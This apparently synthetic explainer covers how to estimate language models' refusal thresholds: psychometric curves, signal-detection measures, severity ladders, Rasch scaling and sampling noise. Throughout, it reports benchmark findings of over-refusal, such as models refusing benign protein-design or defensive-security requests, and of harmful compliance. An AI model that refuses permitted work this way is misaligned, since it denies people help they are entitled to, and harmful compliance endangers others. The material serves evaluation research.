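# Estimating a Language Model's Refusal Threshold with Few Queries

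## What does it mean for a model to have a refusal threshold?

Companies train assistants built on language models, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, to decline some requests. Most requests are far from the boundary between what a model answers and what it declines, but near that boundary a model may answer one request and decline a slightly harsher version of it. The refusal threshold is the point where the model shifts from answering to refusing. By convention, it is the severity at which the model refuses half the time, where severity is a request's position on a graded scale of how harmful or sensitive it is.

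Suppose someone asks for jokes to read out at a friend's birthday dinner, in a ladder of ten versions, each a little crueller than the last. Rung 1 is a gentle line about the friend always being late. Rung 4 mocks his cooking and his haircut, rung 7 mocks his divorce, and rung 10 is a speech meant to make him leave the table in tears. A model that writes the first few and declines the last few switches somewhere on this ladder. A model can err by declining the joke about lateness, which is over-refusal, or by writing the speech at rung 10, which is harmful compliance.

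A developer who lowers the threshold gets less harmful compliance but more over-refusal. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of safety, security and privacy, the models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless borderline questions, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The same trade-off appears between releases. On cyber-related coding tests in June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the opposite pattern for Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused harmless questions about sensitive subjects but was slightly more likely than other recent Claude models to handle a harmful single-message request badly.

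### Why one refusal rate does not locate the switch

The usual way to measure refusal is to send a model a fixed benchmark and count the refusals, but the count depends heavily on the benchmark's contents. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent six models the prompts from ten public test suites. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 0.7% of the harmless prompts in one suite and 45.2% of those in another, though a model ought to answer the requests in both. On the harmful suites it refused 96 to 98%. These results show only that the model switches from answering to refusing somewhere between the easy harmless prompts and the harmful ones, which was predictable without the test.

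Ranking models by a single refusal rate is also misleading. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The wording of each task stayed the same and only the target protein changed, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen to one from the most tightly regulated agents and toxins. The results for four of the 19 models show how much the overall rate leaves out.

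| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate, but it refuses nearly everything and so barely distinguishes the tiers. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh, though its refusals separate benign from dual-use prompts better than any other model's. The overall refusal rate rose by 16 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, and Weidener and colleagues found that 21 of the 23 newly refused prompts were benign, so the increase is little evidence of extra caution about dangerous work.

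Anyone measuring a refusal threshold has to decide whether it belongs to the model or to the whole service. Providers put classifiers in front of their models, and the model never replies to a request that a classifier stops. For Claude Opus 5, Jordan's screen of 7,664 prompts recorded 794 stops by the input classifier and 790 refusals written by the model itself. The classifier and the model can have quite different thresholds. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively and passed the affected queries to another model, so a user whose request crossed the threshold might still get an answer from that model.

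### The psychometric function

What locates the switch is the probability of refusal at each severity. Psychologists call such a curve a psychometric function, and a common form, written for refusals, is

P(refuse | x) = g + (1 − g − l) · F((x − a)/s)

Here x is the severity of the request and F is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half at zero, usually the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) or the cumulative normal distribution. The four other letters describe the model:

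- a, the threshold, slides the whole curve up or down the ladder.
- s, the scale, sets how many rungs the change takes. A small s means a steep slope.
- g, the guess rate, is the share of refusals recorded at the mildest end, whatever the severity.
- l, the lapse rate, is the share of answers recorded at the most severe end, again whatever the severity.

The names "guess" and "lapse" come from experiments on people, who guess when they see nothing and sometimes press the wrong button even when they see clearly. With a language model, g and l also include mistakes by the judge, which is the model, classifier or person that labels each reply as a refusal or an answer.

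The birthday joke example uses a logistic F with a = 6, g = 0.02 and l = 0.04, and two values of s.

| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, s = 0.8 | 2% | 3% | 4% | 9% | 23% | 49% | 75% | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Refusals, s = 0.2 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 49% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

With s = 0.2, the model goes from rarely refusing at rung 5 to almost always refusing at rung 7. With s = 0.8, the refusal rate rises gradually over several rungs, so a single reply at rung 5 or 7 is weak evidence about where the midpoint is. The gentler curve also shows the problem with benchmarks. Its average refusal rate is 8% over rungs 1 to 5, 80% over rungs 6 to 10, and 44% over all ten. A model that refused 44% of requests at random on every rung would get the same overall score despite having no meaningful threshold.

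The refusal rate at rung 6 is 49% rather than 50% because g and l differ. The curve's height at x = a is (1 + g − l)/2, so a is exactly the half-refusal point only when g and l are equal. The difference hardly matters when both rates are small. But if a model refused a fifth of all requests regardless of content (g = 0.2, l = 0), its refusal rate at a would be 60%, and the half-refusal point would be about 0.4 rungs below a.

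Some curves never reach one half on the ladder. In the protein-design tests, Llama 3.3 70B refused at most 0.4% of prompts in any tier, so we can say only that its threshold, if it has one, is above the top rung. Software will still fit a curve to such data and report a value for a. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* when they fitted logistic curves to models' yes-or-no judgements about whether using a tool was wise. In 9 of the 21 models whose crossing point looked well determined, the rate of "yes" never reached one half, so the crossing came from the fitted curve, not the data. They interpret only the sign and rank of those values, and report crossings beyond the ends of their scale as bounds.

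Real ladders are often coarse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) used five levels of harm and found a refusal rate of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. The half-refusal point is therefore between those two levels, probably nearer to 4, but without measurements in between, we cannot say much about the slope.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Many benchmarks have no ladder, only a pile of harmful requests and a pile of harmless ones. Signal detection theory gets two numbers out of that. It supposes that each request carries some amount of evidence of harm, that harmful requests carry more on average, that the two piles overlap, and that the model refuses whenever the evidence passes a bar. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests (the hit rate) and FA the refusal rate on harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). Then

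d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity d' is the distance between the distributions of harmless and harmful requests, and the criterion c is the refusal threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. A lower c means more refusals. At c = 0, the model refuses harmless requests as often as it answers harmful ones.

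For example, in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests as plain text.

| Model | Harmless refused (FA) | Harmful refused (H) | z(FA) | z(H) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 71.0% | −1.57 | 0.55 | 2.1 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 40.6% | 97.1% | −0.24 | 1.90 | 2.1 | −0.83 |

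The two models distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well, but the Qwen model has a lower threshold for refusing. It therefore refuses far more of the harmful requests, and a safety leaderboard would rank it well ahead. Models can also differ in sensitivity. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found large differences in both sensitivity (d') and threshold (c) across 13 models.

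Zhang and colleagues call c "the refusal threshold", and this invites confusion with a. The threshold a is a place on a ladder, in rungs. The criterion c is measured from the middle of whichever two piles of requests the tester happened to choose. A simple case shows how they are related. Let F be the normal curve, set g and l to zero, and put all the harmless requests on one rung x₀ and all the harmful ones on a higher rung x₁, with m halfway between. The formulas then reduce to

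d' = (x₁ − x₀)/s

c = (a − m)/s

For a model with a = 6 and s = 2, a benchmark with harmless requests on rung 4 and harmful ones on rung 8 gives c = 0, so the model looks perfectly balanced. A milder benchmark, with harmless requests on rung 2 and harmful ones on rung 6, gives c = +1, and the same model looks lax because it answers half of the "harmful" requests. The value of d' also depends on the benchmark. It is 2 on both of these, but it would fall to 1 on a benchmark that used rungs 5 and 7.

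Dong and colleagues make the same objection to criteria from binary labels, that they depend on each benchmark's mix of examples and so do not compare across benchmarks. Their remedy was a scale. A fixed rule scored each question from −3 to +3 according to how much the tool would help, with zero as the boundary for every model. On that scale the crossing point followed the ratio c/d' almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999. The simple case above predicts a link of this kind, since dividing c by d' cancels s and leaves (a − m)/(x₁ − x₀), the distance of the threshold from the midpoint as a fraction of the gap. (Their symbols differ from the ones used here. Their a is a slope and the crossing point is τ.)

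So c is still useful where there is no ladder, as long as the requests stay fixed while something else changes, such as the system prompt or the model version. It is a poor way to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Its meaning also depends on what counted as the "signal". Gondil reports a criterion of −0.86 for Llama 3.1 405B, but the model's task was to predict its own refusals, so the number measures a bias in those predictions.

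### Where the methods come from, and why queries are scarce

Threshold measurement began with the senses, when Gustav Fechner, a physicist in Leipzig, set out the classical methods in 1860, building on Ernst Heinrich Weber's experiments on touch. Researchers soon found the word "threshold" slightly misleading, because it suggests a barrier. When Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had volunteers compare weights, every difference they tested, however small, had some effect on the answers. Detection became gradually less likely as the difference shrank, so the threshold is the point on a smooth curve where detection reaches a chosen percentage.

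In the 1940s several groups independently developed a procedure that needed fewer tests. Engineers testing explosives dropped a weight on a sample, then lowered the next drop if the sample exploded and raised it if it didn't. The heights soon hovered around the one that set off half the samples. Georg von Békésy applied the same idea to hearing tests. Toxicologists had a similar problem in finding the dose that kills half the animals, as do researchers running early clinical trials, who look for the dose that harms a small, tolerable share of patients, say 20 or 30%.

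Refusal is easier to measure than hearing in one respect. In a hearing test, a person's general readiness to say "yes, I heard it" distorts the measured threshold, but a model's general readiness to refuse is a large part of what a refusal test is meant to measure. Choosing a scale is harder for refusal, because the cruelty of a birthday joke has no physical units like those for loudness.

People who test language models, like researchers in these other fields, have reason to limit the number of trials. A plain grid of ten rungs with 20 trials on each takes 200 queries for one topic on one model. Fifty topics take 10,000, and every reply needs at least one judge. Jordan's single pass over the public suites took 45,984 conversations, and sampling four more replies to each refused prompt outside the harmful suites took another 18,072. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran their ten open-weight models on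 850 requests but, because of inference costs, ran the three frontier models on only 28 to 30. Samples that small limit how high d' can go. The usual correction, which keeps z finite when a rate is 0 or 1, adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. With 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones therefore scores only about 3.7.

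The results also go out of date. Refusals of benign requests rose from 33% to 77% between two consecutive Opus releases. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's main experiment were unpinned, so anyone who repeats it will be testing whatever the provider is serving by then.

A fixed grid wastes many of its queries. On the gentler curve for the birthday jokes, half the queries go to rungs 1 to 3, 9 and 10, where the replies are about 94% predictable or better. Staircases move severity up or down after each reply, and Bayesian methods choose the next request from everything seen so far. Both spend most of those queries near the switch instead.

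## Can requests be graded on one scale of severity?

Staircase and Bayesian methods work only if the ladder of requests meets four conditions. The tester must know which of any two requests is more severe. The model must refuse each request at least as often as any less severe one. Only one property may change from one request to the next. There must be enough requests near the point where the model starts refusing to locate it.

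The birthday jokes meet these conditions only roughly. Everyone would agree that a speech meant to make the friend leave in tears is crueller than a line about lateness, but people may well disagree about whether mocking a man's divorce is worse than mocking his weight. Rung 10 is also the only rung that includes a stated intention to hurt. If a model declined only that rung, we could not tell whether the cruelty of the jokes or the stated intention caused the refusal.

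Vocabulary can interfere in the same way. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which draws on 2,390 real examples from a student cyber-defence competition, found that models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. If the upper rungs of a ladder use more alarming words, the measured threshold partly reflects the model's sensitivity to those words.

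### Rungs have no natural spacing

Because severity has no physical unit, a tester who numbers ten requests from 1 to 10 is simply assuming that the steps are equal.

Suppose a model refuses 20% of the time at rung 5 and 80% at rung 6. A logistic curve through those two points has its threshold at 5.5 and a scale s of 0.36 rungs. A second tester thinks the step between these two requests is three times as large as the other steps, and numbers them 5 and 8. The curve now has its threshold at 6.5 and an s of 1.08, and it fits the same replies equally well.

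Under either numbering, the model switches between the same pair of requests, and two models stay in the same order if one switches lower on the ladder than the other. The slope and the distance between two models' thresholds change with the numbering, so they mean little unless the tester can justify the spacing. A good fit to one model doesn't justify it, because some choice of spacing will make almost any rising curve look logistic. Fitting several models on the same ladder is a real test, because one spacing has to suit them all.

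### Ladders built by hand

The safest way to build a ladder by hand is to keep one request and change one thing in it. Weidener and colleagues took this approach with 47 protein-design tasks, changing the target protein and ordering the versions by official classifications. The borderline targets come from organisms that require high-containment laboratories or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. The dual-use targets are toxins, or come from organisms that require the highest containment or that the US government regulates as "select agents". The team also checked that prompts in the three tiers had similar lengths and that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier. The match is still imperfect, because the versions in the published example name different modelling software. The dual-use version also describes its target as a select agent, so a model could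 react to that label without recognising the protein.

Each of 19 models received every prompt five times, and overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure how well refusals followed the tiers, the study used Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on the dual-use tier minus the rate on the benign tier. A model that refuses both tiers equally often scores 0, and one that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign prompts scores 1. Grok 4.20 scored 0.787, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.667, Opus 4.7 scored 0.234 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.038. J ignores the borderline tier, so it does not show where a model starts refusing. Opus 4.6 refused most borderline prompts and Grok refused about half, so the threshold for Opus 4.6 is between the benign and borderline tiers, while Grok's is close to the borderline tier.

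Another option is to vary who would be harmed. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, where the affected party was an individual, a group or a society. For power grabs, in which the user takes power from someone else, refusal rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a society. The study detected no such trend for requests in which the user gains power at nobody's expense, but models refused only 3.1% of those, which leaves little room for a trend to show. The control requests, which shift no power, are better evidence that the trend doesn't hold for every kind of request, because models refused 20.3% of them and the size of the affected party made no detectable difference. The size of the affected party can therefore serve as a scale of severity for some requests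 but not for others.

Ordering requests by kind was more reliable than ordering them by the size of the target. All 24 models refused power grabs most often, requests to weaken someone else less often, and requests for harmless self-advancement least often.

Gondil graded whole requests instead of changing one part of them. Each of ten topics, such as weapons, fraud and privacy, has five requests at every level except level 3, which has ten. The top-level requests come from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Gondil called level 3 "borderline", but the refusal rate was 0.3% there and 57% at level 4, so level 3 was mislabeled.

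That 57% is also hard to interpret because it averages 50 different requests. A model might refuse each of them about half the time, or always refuse half of them and always answer the rest. Gondil favours something like the second reading because at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40 and 60%. But each request came in only three wordings. With one reply to each, the possible rates are 0, 33, 67 and 100%, so almost no request could fall in that range. Gondil also counts 32 to 38 requests with mixed replies for the two Claude models and 75 for GPT-5.2. If models almost never refused at level 3 or below, most of these requests must come from the 100 in the top two levels, so mixed replies were common where models switch from answering to refusing.

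Experts can also sort the requests. For SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 15 specialists wrote 542 biology prompts in three risk groups and agreed on them over three rounds. The harmless prompts that overcautious models refused were mostly right next to the dangerous areas, as we would expect if the models ranked requests in roughly the same order as the experts. The middle group is a problem for a single scale because the right response depends on who is asking as well as on the request. SecureBio wants models to refuse these prompts from the general public but answer them for verified researchers.

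A fourth approach is to write rules for making a request worse by degrees. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in a separate benchmark, also called *RefusalBench*, for a different kind of refusal, where a model should decline to answer because its source text is unreliable. They took questions that leading models had answered correctly and had language models introduce six kinds of flaws, such as contradictions or missing facts, at three intensities. A competent model should still answer at low intensity and refuse at medium and high intensity. Unlike most scales, this one therefore defines where a model should switch from answering to refusing. In the version with a single source document, models refused more often at each step from low to high intensity.

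The grading was harder than the rules suggest because the models that checked the altered questions often disagreed. The team kept a question only when every checker approved it. The six kinds of flaw also differed greatly in difficulty, so a medium flaw of one kind is not equivalent to a medium flaw of another. Models handled missing information well but almost never gave the right refusal when a question asked for more detail than the text could support.

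### Letting data place the rungs

Instead of assigning numbers, a tester can ask people or models to compare requests two at a time. L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist, set out the method in 1927 and soon used it to scale attitudes, for example by having people compare statements about capital punishment. It assumes that each request has a true position, that a judge's impression of it varies around that position, and that the judge picks whichever request seems more severe at that moment. In the simplest version all impressions vary by the same amount and independently, and then

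S_i − S_j = z(p_ij)

where p_ij is the share of comparisons in which judges call request i more severe than request j, S is a request's position, and z is the conversion from proportions to the bell curve used for d'. The unit of the scale is the spread of the difference between two impressions.

For example, if 84% of judges call the divorce joke crueller than the haircut joke, the two are about 1 unit apart. If 93% call the tearful speech crueller than the divorce joke, those two are about 1.5 units apart. The speech should then be about 2.5 units above the haircut joke, and about 99% of judges should call it crueller. If only 80% do, the judges are not using a single scale. Replacing the bell curve with a logistic one gives the Bradley–Terry model, which works in much the same way.

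Comparing the severity of requests in pairs uses no queries to the model under test, and one set of positions can serve many models. Ten requests make 45 pairs, so 20 judgements per pair requires 900 judgements. If two requests are so far apart that every judge agrees which is more severe, z is infinite, and the tester needs intermediate requests to link them. A larger limitation is that the positions reflect what the judges consider severe, while the tested model may refuse on some other basis.

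The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, takes the positions from the replies themselves. In an exam,

P(pass) = logistic(ability − difficulty)

For refusals, "passing" means answering, a model's "ability" is its permissiveness θ, and a request's "difficulty" is its severity b. The probability of refusal is logistic(b − θ). A model with θ = 1 should refuse a request with b = 3 about 88% of the time, and a model with θ = 3 should refuse it half the time. This is the psychometric function with a = θ, s = 1 and no guesses or lapses, so a model's threshold and the positions of the requests are on the same scale. A tester sends many requests to many models and fits every θ and b at once. Adding the same number to every θ and b doesn't change the predictions, so the tester fixes the zero point, usually by setting the average b to 0.

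The Rasch model predicts that moving from one request to a more severe one raises the log-odds of refusal by the same amount in every language model. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the refusal rate. The refusal rates that Weidener and colleagues report for each tier allow a rough check of this prediction.

| Model | Step from benign to borderline | Step from borderline to dual-use |
|---|---|---|
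| Grok 4.20 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.1 | −0.5 |

Chance could explain the small negative steps, but not the gap between 3.6 and −0.2. No single spacing of the three tiers fits all four models, even if each model has its own slope. A slope multiplies both of a model's steps by the same factor, so it can't change their ratio, and Grok's first step is almost three times its second while GPT-5.4 Mini's two steps are equal.

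When language models order or space requests differently, software will still fit the Rasch model and report a threshold for each language model. Two models with the same reported threshold might then refuse quite different requests. An adaptive test would also waste queries, since a request near the point where most models start refusing could be far from that point for the model under test. Testers can drop the requests that fit worst, or estimate each request's position separately for each model, though this usually takes more queries than finding the threshold itself.

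### Is severity one dimension?

Jordan tested whether a request's topic determines its severity. The test used 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or text to send, each of which a particular model had refused on some tries and answered on others. A language model rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the model that had sometimes refused the original received the new version four times. In 263 of the 265 cases, it never refused. Jordan calculates that about 29 such cases would have occurred by chance if the rewriting had made no difference.

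Jordan did not run a control that reworded the requests while still asking for usable content, so part of the effect might come from the rewording. The experiment also left out the openly harmful prompts. Still, the effect is so large that severity cannot depend on topic alone. A ladder that moves up from explanations to instructions changes two things at once, even if every rung is about the same subject.

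This does not rule out a single scale. Asking for an explanation is milder than asking for instructions, so the new versions may just be several steps lower on the same scale. A single scale fails only if the order of severity differs between models, and the protein-design results show that it does. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused bioinformatics scripting less than any other type of task, at 47 to 48%, while GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the same scripting prompts but only 57% of the structure-prediction prompts.

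The type of task can also affect refusals more than the target does. The four Claude models together refused 83.6% of requests to design enzymes from ordinary human proteins but only 35.0% of scripting requests about borderline pathogens.

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful requests as a control, and these produced another reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of dual-use prompts and 96.0% of control prompts, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1% of dual-use prompts and only 10.7% of control prompts. Labelling may explain some of this difference, because the team used a panel of judges for the dual-use prompts but phrase matching for the control prompts, which missed some hedged refusals. But even counting only direct refusals, GPT-5.4 Mini refused 27.2% of dual-use prompts, still more than its rate on the control prompts, so the reversal is probably real.

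The reported negative correlation between DeepSeek R1's refusals and those of the Claude models is less convincing. R1 refused in only about two of 705 replies (0.3%), so the correlation probably comes mostly from off-topic and truncated replies.

A model that refuses a lot of requests of one type tends to refuse a lot of other types too. When Martorell and colleagues ranked their 24 models by refusal rate, the rankings for any two types of request were similar, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.88. This held even for the control requests, which had nothing to do with power. It therefore makes some sense to talk about a model's general readiness to refuse, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that all models put individual requests in the same order.

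The disagreement may arise partly because refusals in different models respond to different features of a request. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied four small open models. In three of them, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's internal activity from one request to a closely matched one and measured how much of the change in refusal this reproduced.

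In OLMo-3, copying a single component associated with harm carried over 33% of the effect on refusal. Copying 16 components that represent broader moral content carried over 24% of that effect, but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements. In Llama 3.1, broad moral content carried over 85% of the effect on refusal, compared with 59% for harm alone. The result for Qwen2.5 was unclear. For the fourth model, GPT-OSS, the only evidence is a correlation, which points to harm.

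A ladder of requests that grow more immoral but not more harmful might therefore raise refusals in Llama and barely change them in OLMo-3. This difference is not established, because the OLMo-3 result comes from only 42 pairs of requests and Reblitz-Richardson gives no confidence interval for the gap between refusals and moral judgements. But the possibility is a reason to test ladders on each model.

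On this evidence, severity behaves like one dimension only within narrow limits, such as when only one property of a single task changes. A threshold has a clear meaning on a ladder that narrow, but it depends heavily on the mixture when the ladder combines different topics and tasks.

### Checking the order before a search

Adaptive methods concentrate their queries on a few rungs, so they can easily miss a reversal elsewhere on the ladder. The tester should look for reversals first, with trials spread evenly across the ladder. One simple check takes 50 queries. It uses five rungs, including the top and bottom, with ten differently worded items on each, and the tester sends each item once as the first message of a fresh conversation.

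The lowest and highest severity levels should be tested first. The model should refuse well under half the items at the lowest level and well over half at the highest. Otherwise, the scale has no clear point where the model switches from mostly answering to mostly refusing. OLMo-3 would fail at the highest level, since its refusal rates on a four-level severity scale were 0, 17, 0 and 17%. Kimi K2.6 would fail at the lowest, since it refused nearly all the benign protein prompts.

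Next, the tester looks for falls between neighbouring rungs. Suppose the numbers of refusals out of ten are 0, 1, 4, 2 and 10. The count falls from the third rung to the fourth, so isotonic regression, the standard way to fit a curve that never falls, merges the two and gives both a rate of 30%. If that were the true rate on both rungs, a fall of two or more would happen by chance 23% of the time, so this one is no cause for concern. If the counts were 8 and 2, the merged rate would be 50%, and a fall of six or more would happen by chance only 0.6% of the time. Five rungs have four neighbouring pairs, so a cut-off of about 1% per pair keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%.

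Small dips in refusal rate from one tier to the next are common in real data. Six of the 19 models in the protein-design tests refused some tier less often than the one below it, but five of those dips were smaller than two percentage points. The sixth was GPT-5.5, which refused 57.9% of benign prompts and 51.9% of borderline ones. Weidener and colleagues treat this dip as a sign of poor calibration. With 235 trials per tier, however, it is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the evidence is weaker still because the trials include repeats of the same prompt. They trace the dip to four types of design task. It may be real for those tasks, which is a good reason to run the check separately for each task.

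Ten trials per rung will reliably detect only very large reversals. If the true refusal rate fell from 60% to 30% between two rungs, this check would detect the drop about one time in eight. With 40 trials per rung, it would detect the drop about two times in three, but that takes 200 queries, as many as the plain grid that adaptive testing is meant to replace. A sensible compromise is to run the larger check on a few varied models when building the ladder, and the 50-query version on each new model.

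If the check finds a reversal, the tester should read the replies on the rungs involved. Sometimes one or two badly worded items cause it, and the tester can remove or reorder them. If the reversal depends on the type of task, it is better to split the ladder in two. Either way, the tester should confirm the new order with fresh replies, because an order chosen to fit one batch will always look right on that batch.

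## How noisy is a single answer?

The order check counts each reply as a refusal or an answer, but the same item can get a different label when a tester sends it again, for three possible reasons. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse once and answer the next time. Even without that randomness, rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change a reply. The judge may also give different labels to similar replies, or even to the same reply. Repeating a request averages out the random choice of words, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

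### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to its probability. The temperature setting, T, controls how random the choice is. The software divides every possible token's score by T before turning the scores into probabilities, so a lower T makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At T = 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

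Suppose one early token determines whether a reply is a refusal, and the refusal rate at T = 1 follows a logistic curve with threshold a and scale s. Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds of refusal by T, so the threshold stays at a and the scale becomes sT. A slope therefore means little unless the tester reports the temperature. For example, a model that refuses an item 73% of the time at T = 1 would refuse it 88% of the time at T = 0.5 and every time at T = 0. This is only a rough guide, because real replies depend on many tokens, especially when a model reasons at length first.

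*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model's replies to the same request get different labels. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 replies in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 replies. The table shows how many requests got more than one label across the five replies at each temperature.

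| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

A request counts as flipped if even one of its 20 replies gets an odd label, so these flip rates are not error rates for a single reply. If each reply has a 5% chance of an odd label, the request has a 64% chance of counting as flipped. Using three labels instead of two also adds flips. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate over all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting them as compliance lowered it to 17.8%.

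A more direct measure is how often one reply matches the majority label for its request. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that this happened 98.7% of the time at T = 0, 90.3% at T = 1 and 92.5% with all four temperatures pooled. These figures are slightly inflated because each reply is itself one of the 5 or 20 that determine the majority.

The study used no severity ladder, so it doesn't show how noise changes as a request approaches the threshold. Most of its requests were probably well past the threshold, since Llama refused 83% of the time. The instability was mostly in particular kinds of request. For 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. An average over mostly clear cases understates the noise in an adaptive test, which aims for requests that the model refuses about half the time.

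There is less evidence on frontier models. For each of six models, Jordan took the prompts outside the harmful suites that the model had refused once and sent them to it four more times. Among the prompts with enough agreed labels, the share that got both refusals and answers was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four replies will miss a lot of variation, though. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, there is about a 66% chance that all four replies will be refusals.

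The shares also depend on how Jordan counts replies on which the two judges disagree. When Jordan counted all of these as non-refusals, the mixed share rose for all six models, to between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan therefore treats the shares as rough orders of magnitude and advises against ranking models by them.

Some systems are much more consistent. In the protein-design tests, which ran at a temperature of 0.7, Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed on whether to refuse in only 6 of 703 matched trials, even though both models refused about a third of the benign prompts. Two replies from the same model should disagree even less often, on average, so repeating one of these prompts should change whether the model refuses less than 1% of the time.

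### Numerical variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but does not guarantee identical replies. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied, and the two replies may diverge completely from that point.

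Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a seed controls only the random draws (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). One remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab released such batch-invariant code in 2025, and serving frameworks have begun to adopt it, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Another remedy is higher numerical precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic considerably reduced the variation in output at temperature 0. It also found that this output depended on the type and number of graphics processors. Someone testing a commercial model through its public interface usually can't control the software, precision or hardware.

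*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation barely changed token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changed those between 0.2 and 0.8. If an early token determines whether the model refuses, numerical noise will be greatest near the threshold, where most of an adaptive test's queries fall.

Changing the batch conditions rarely turns a refusal into an answer or the reverse. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared replies to the same prompts at temperature 0 under different batch conditions. In three small models, 0.51% of the safety labels changed. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal counted as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. In a larger test of 15 models,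 without the same correction, rates ranged from 0 to 2.39%. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the unstable cases, 22 labels changed again with standard software and none changed with batch-invariant code.

Larsen's flip rates of 5 to 12% at temperature 0 look far higher, but they cover five replies and three labels, and part of the variation comes from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, and the judge still labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips. The same calculation for Llama attributes only about 1 flip in 45 to the judge. Larsen ran this judge at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were partly random.

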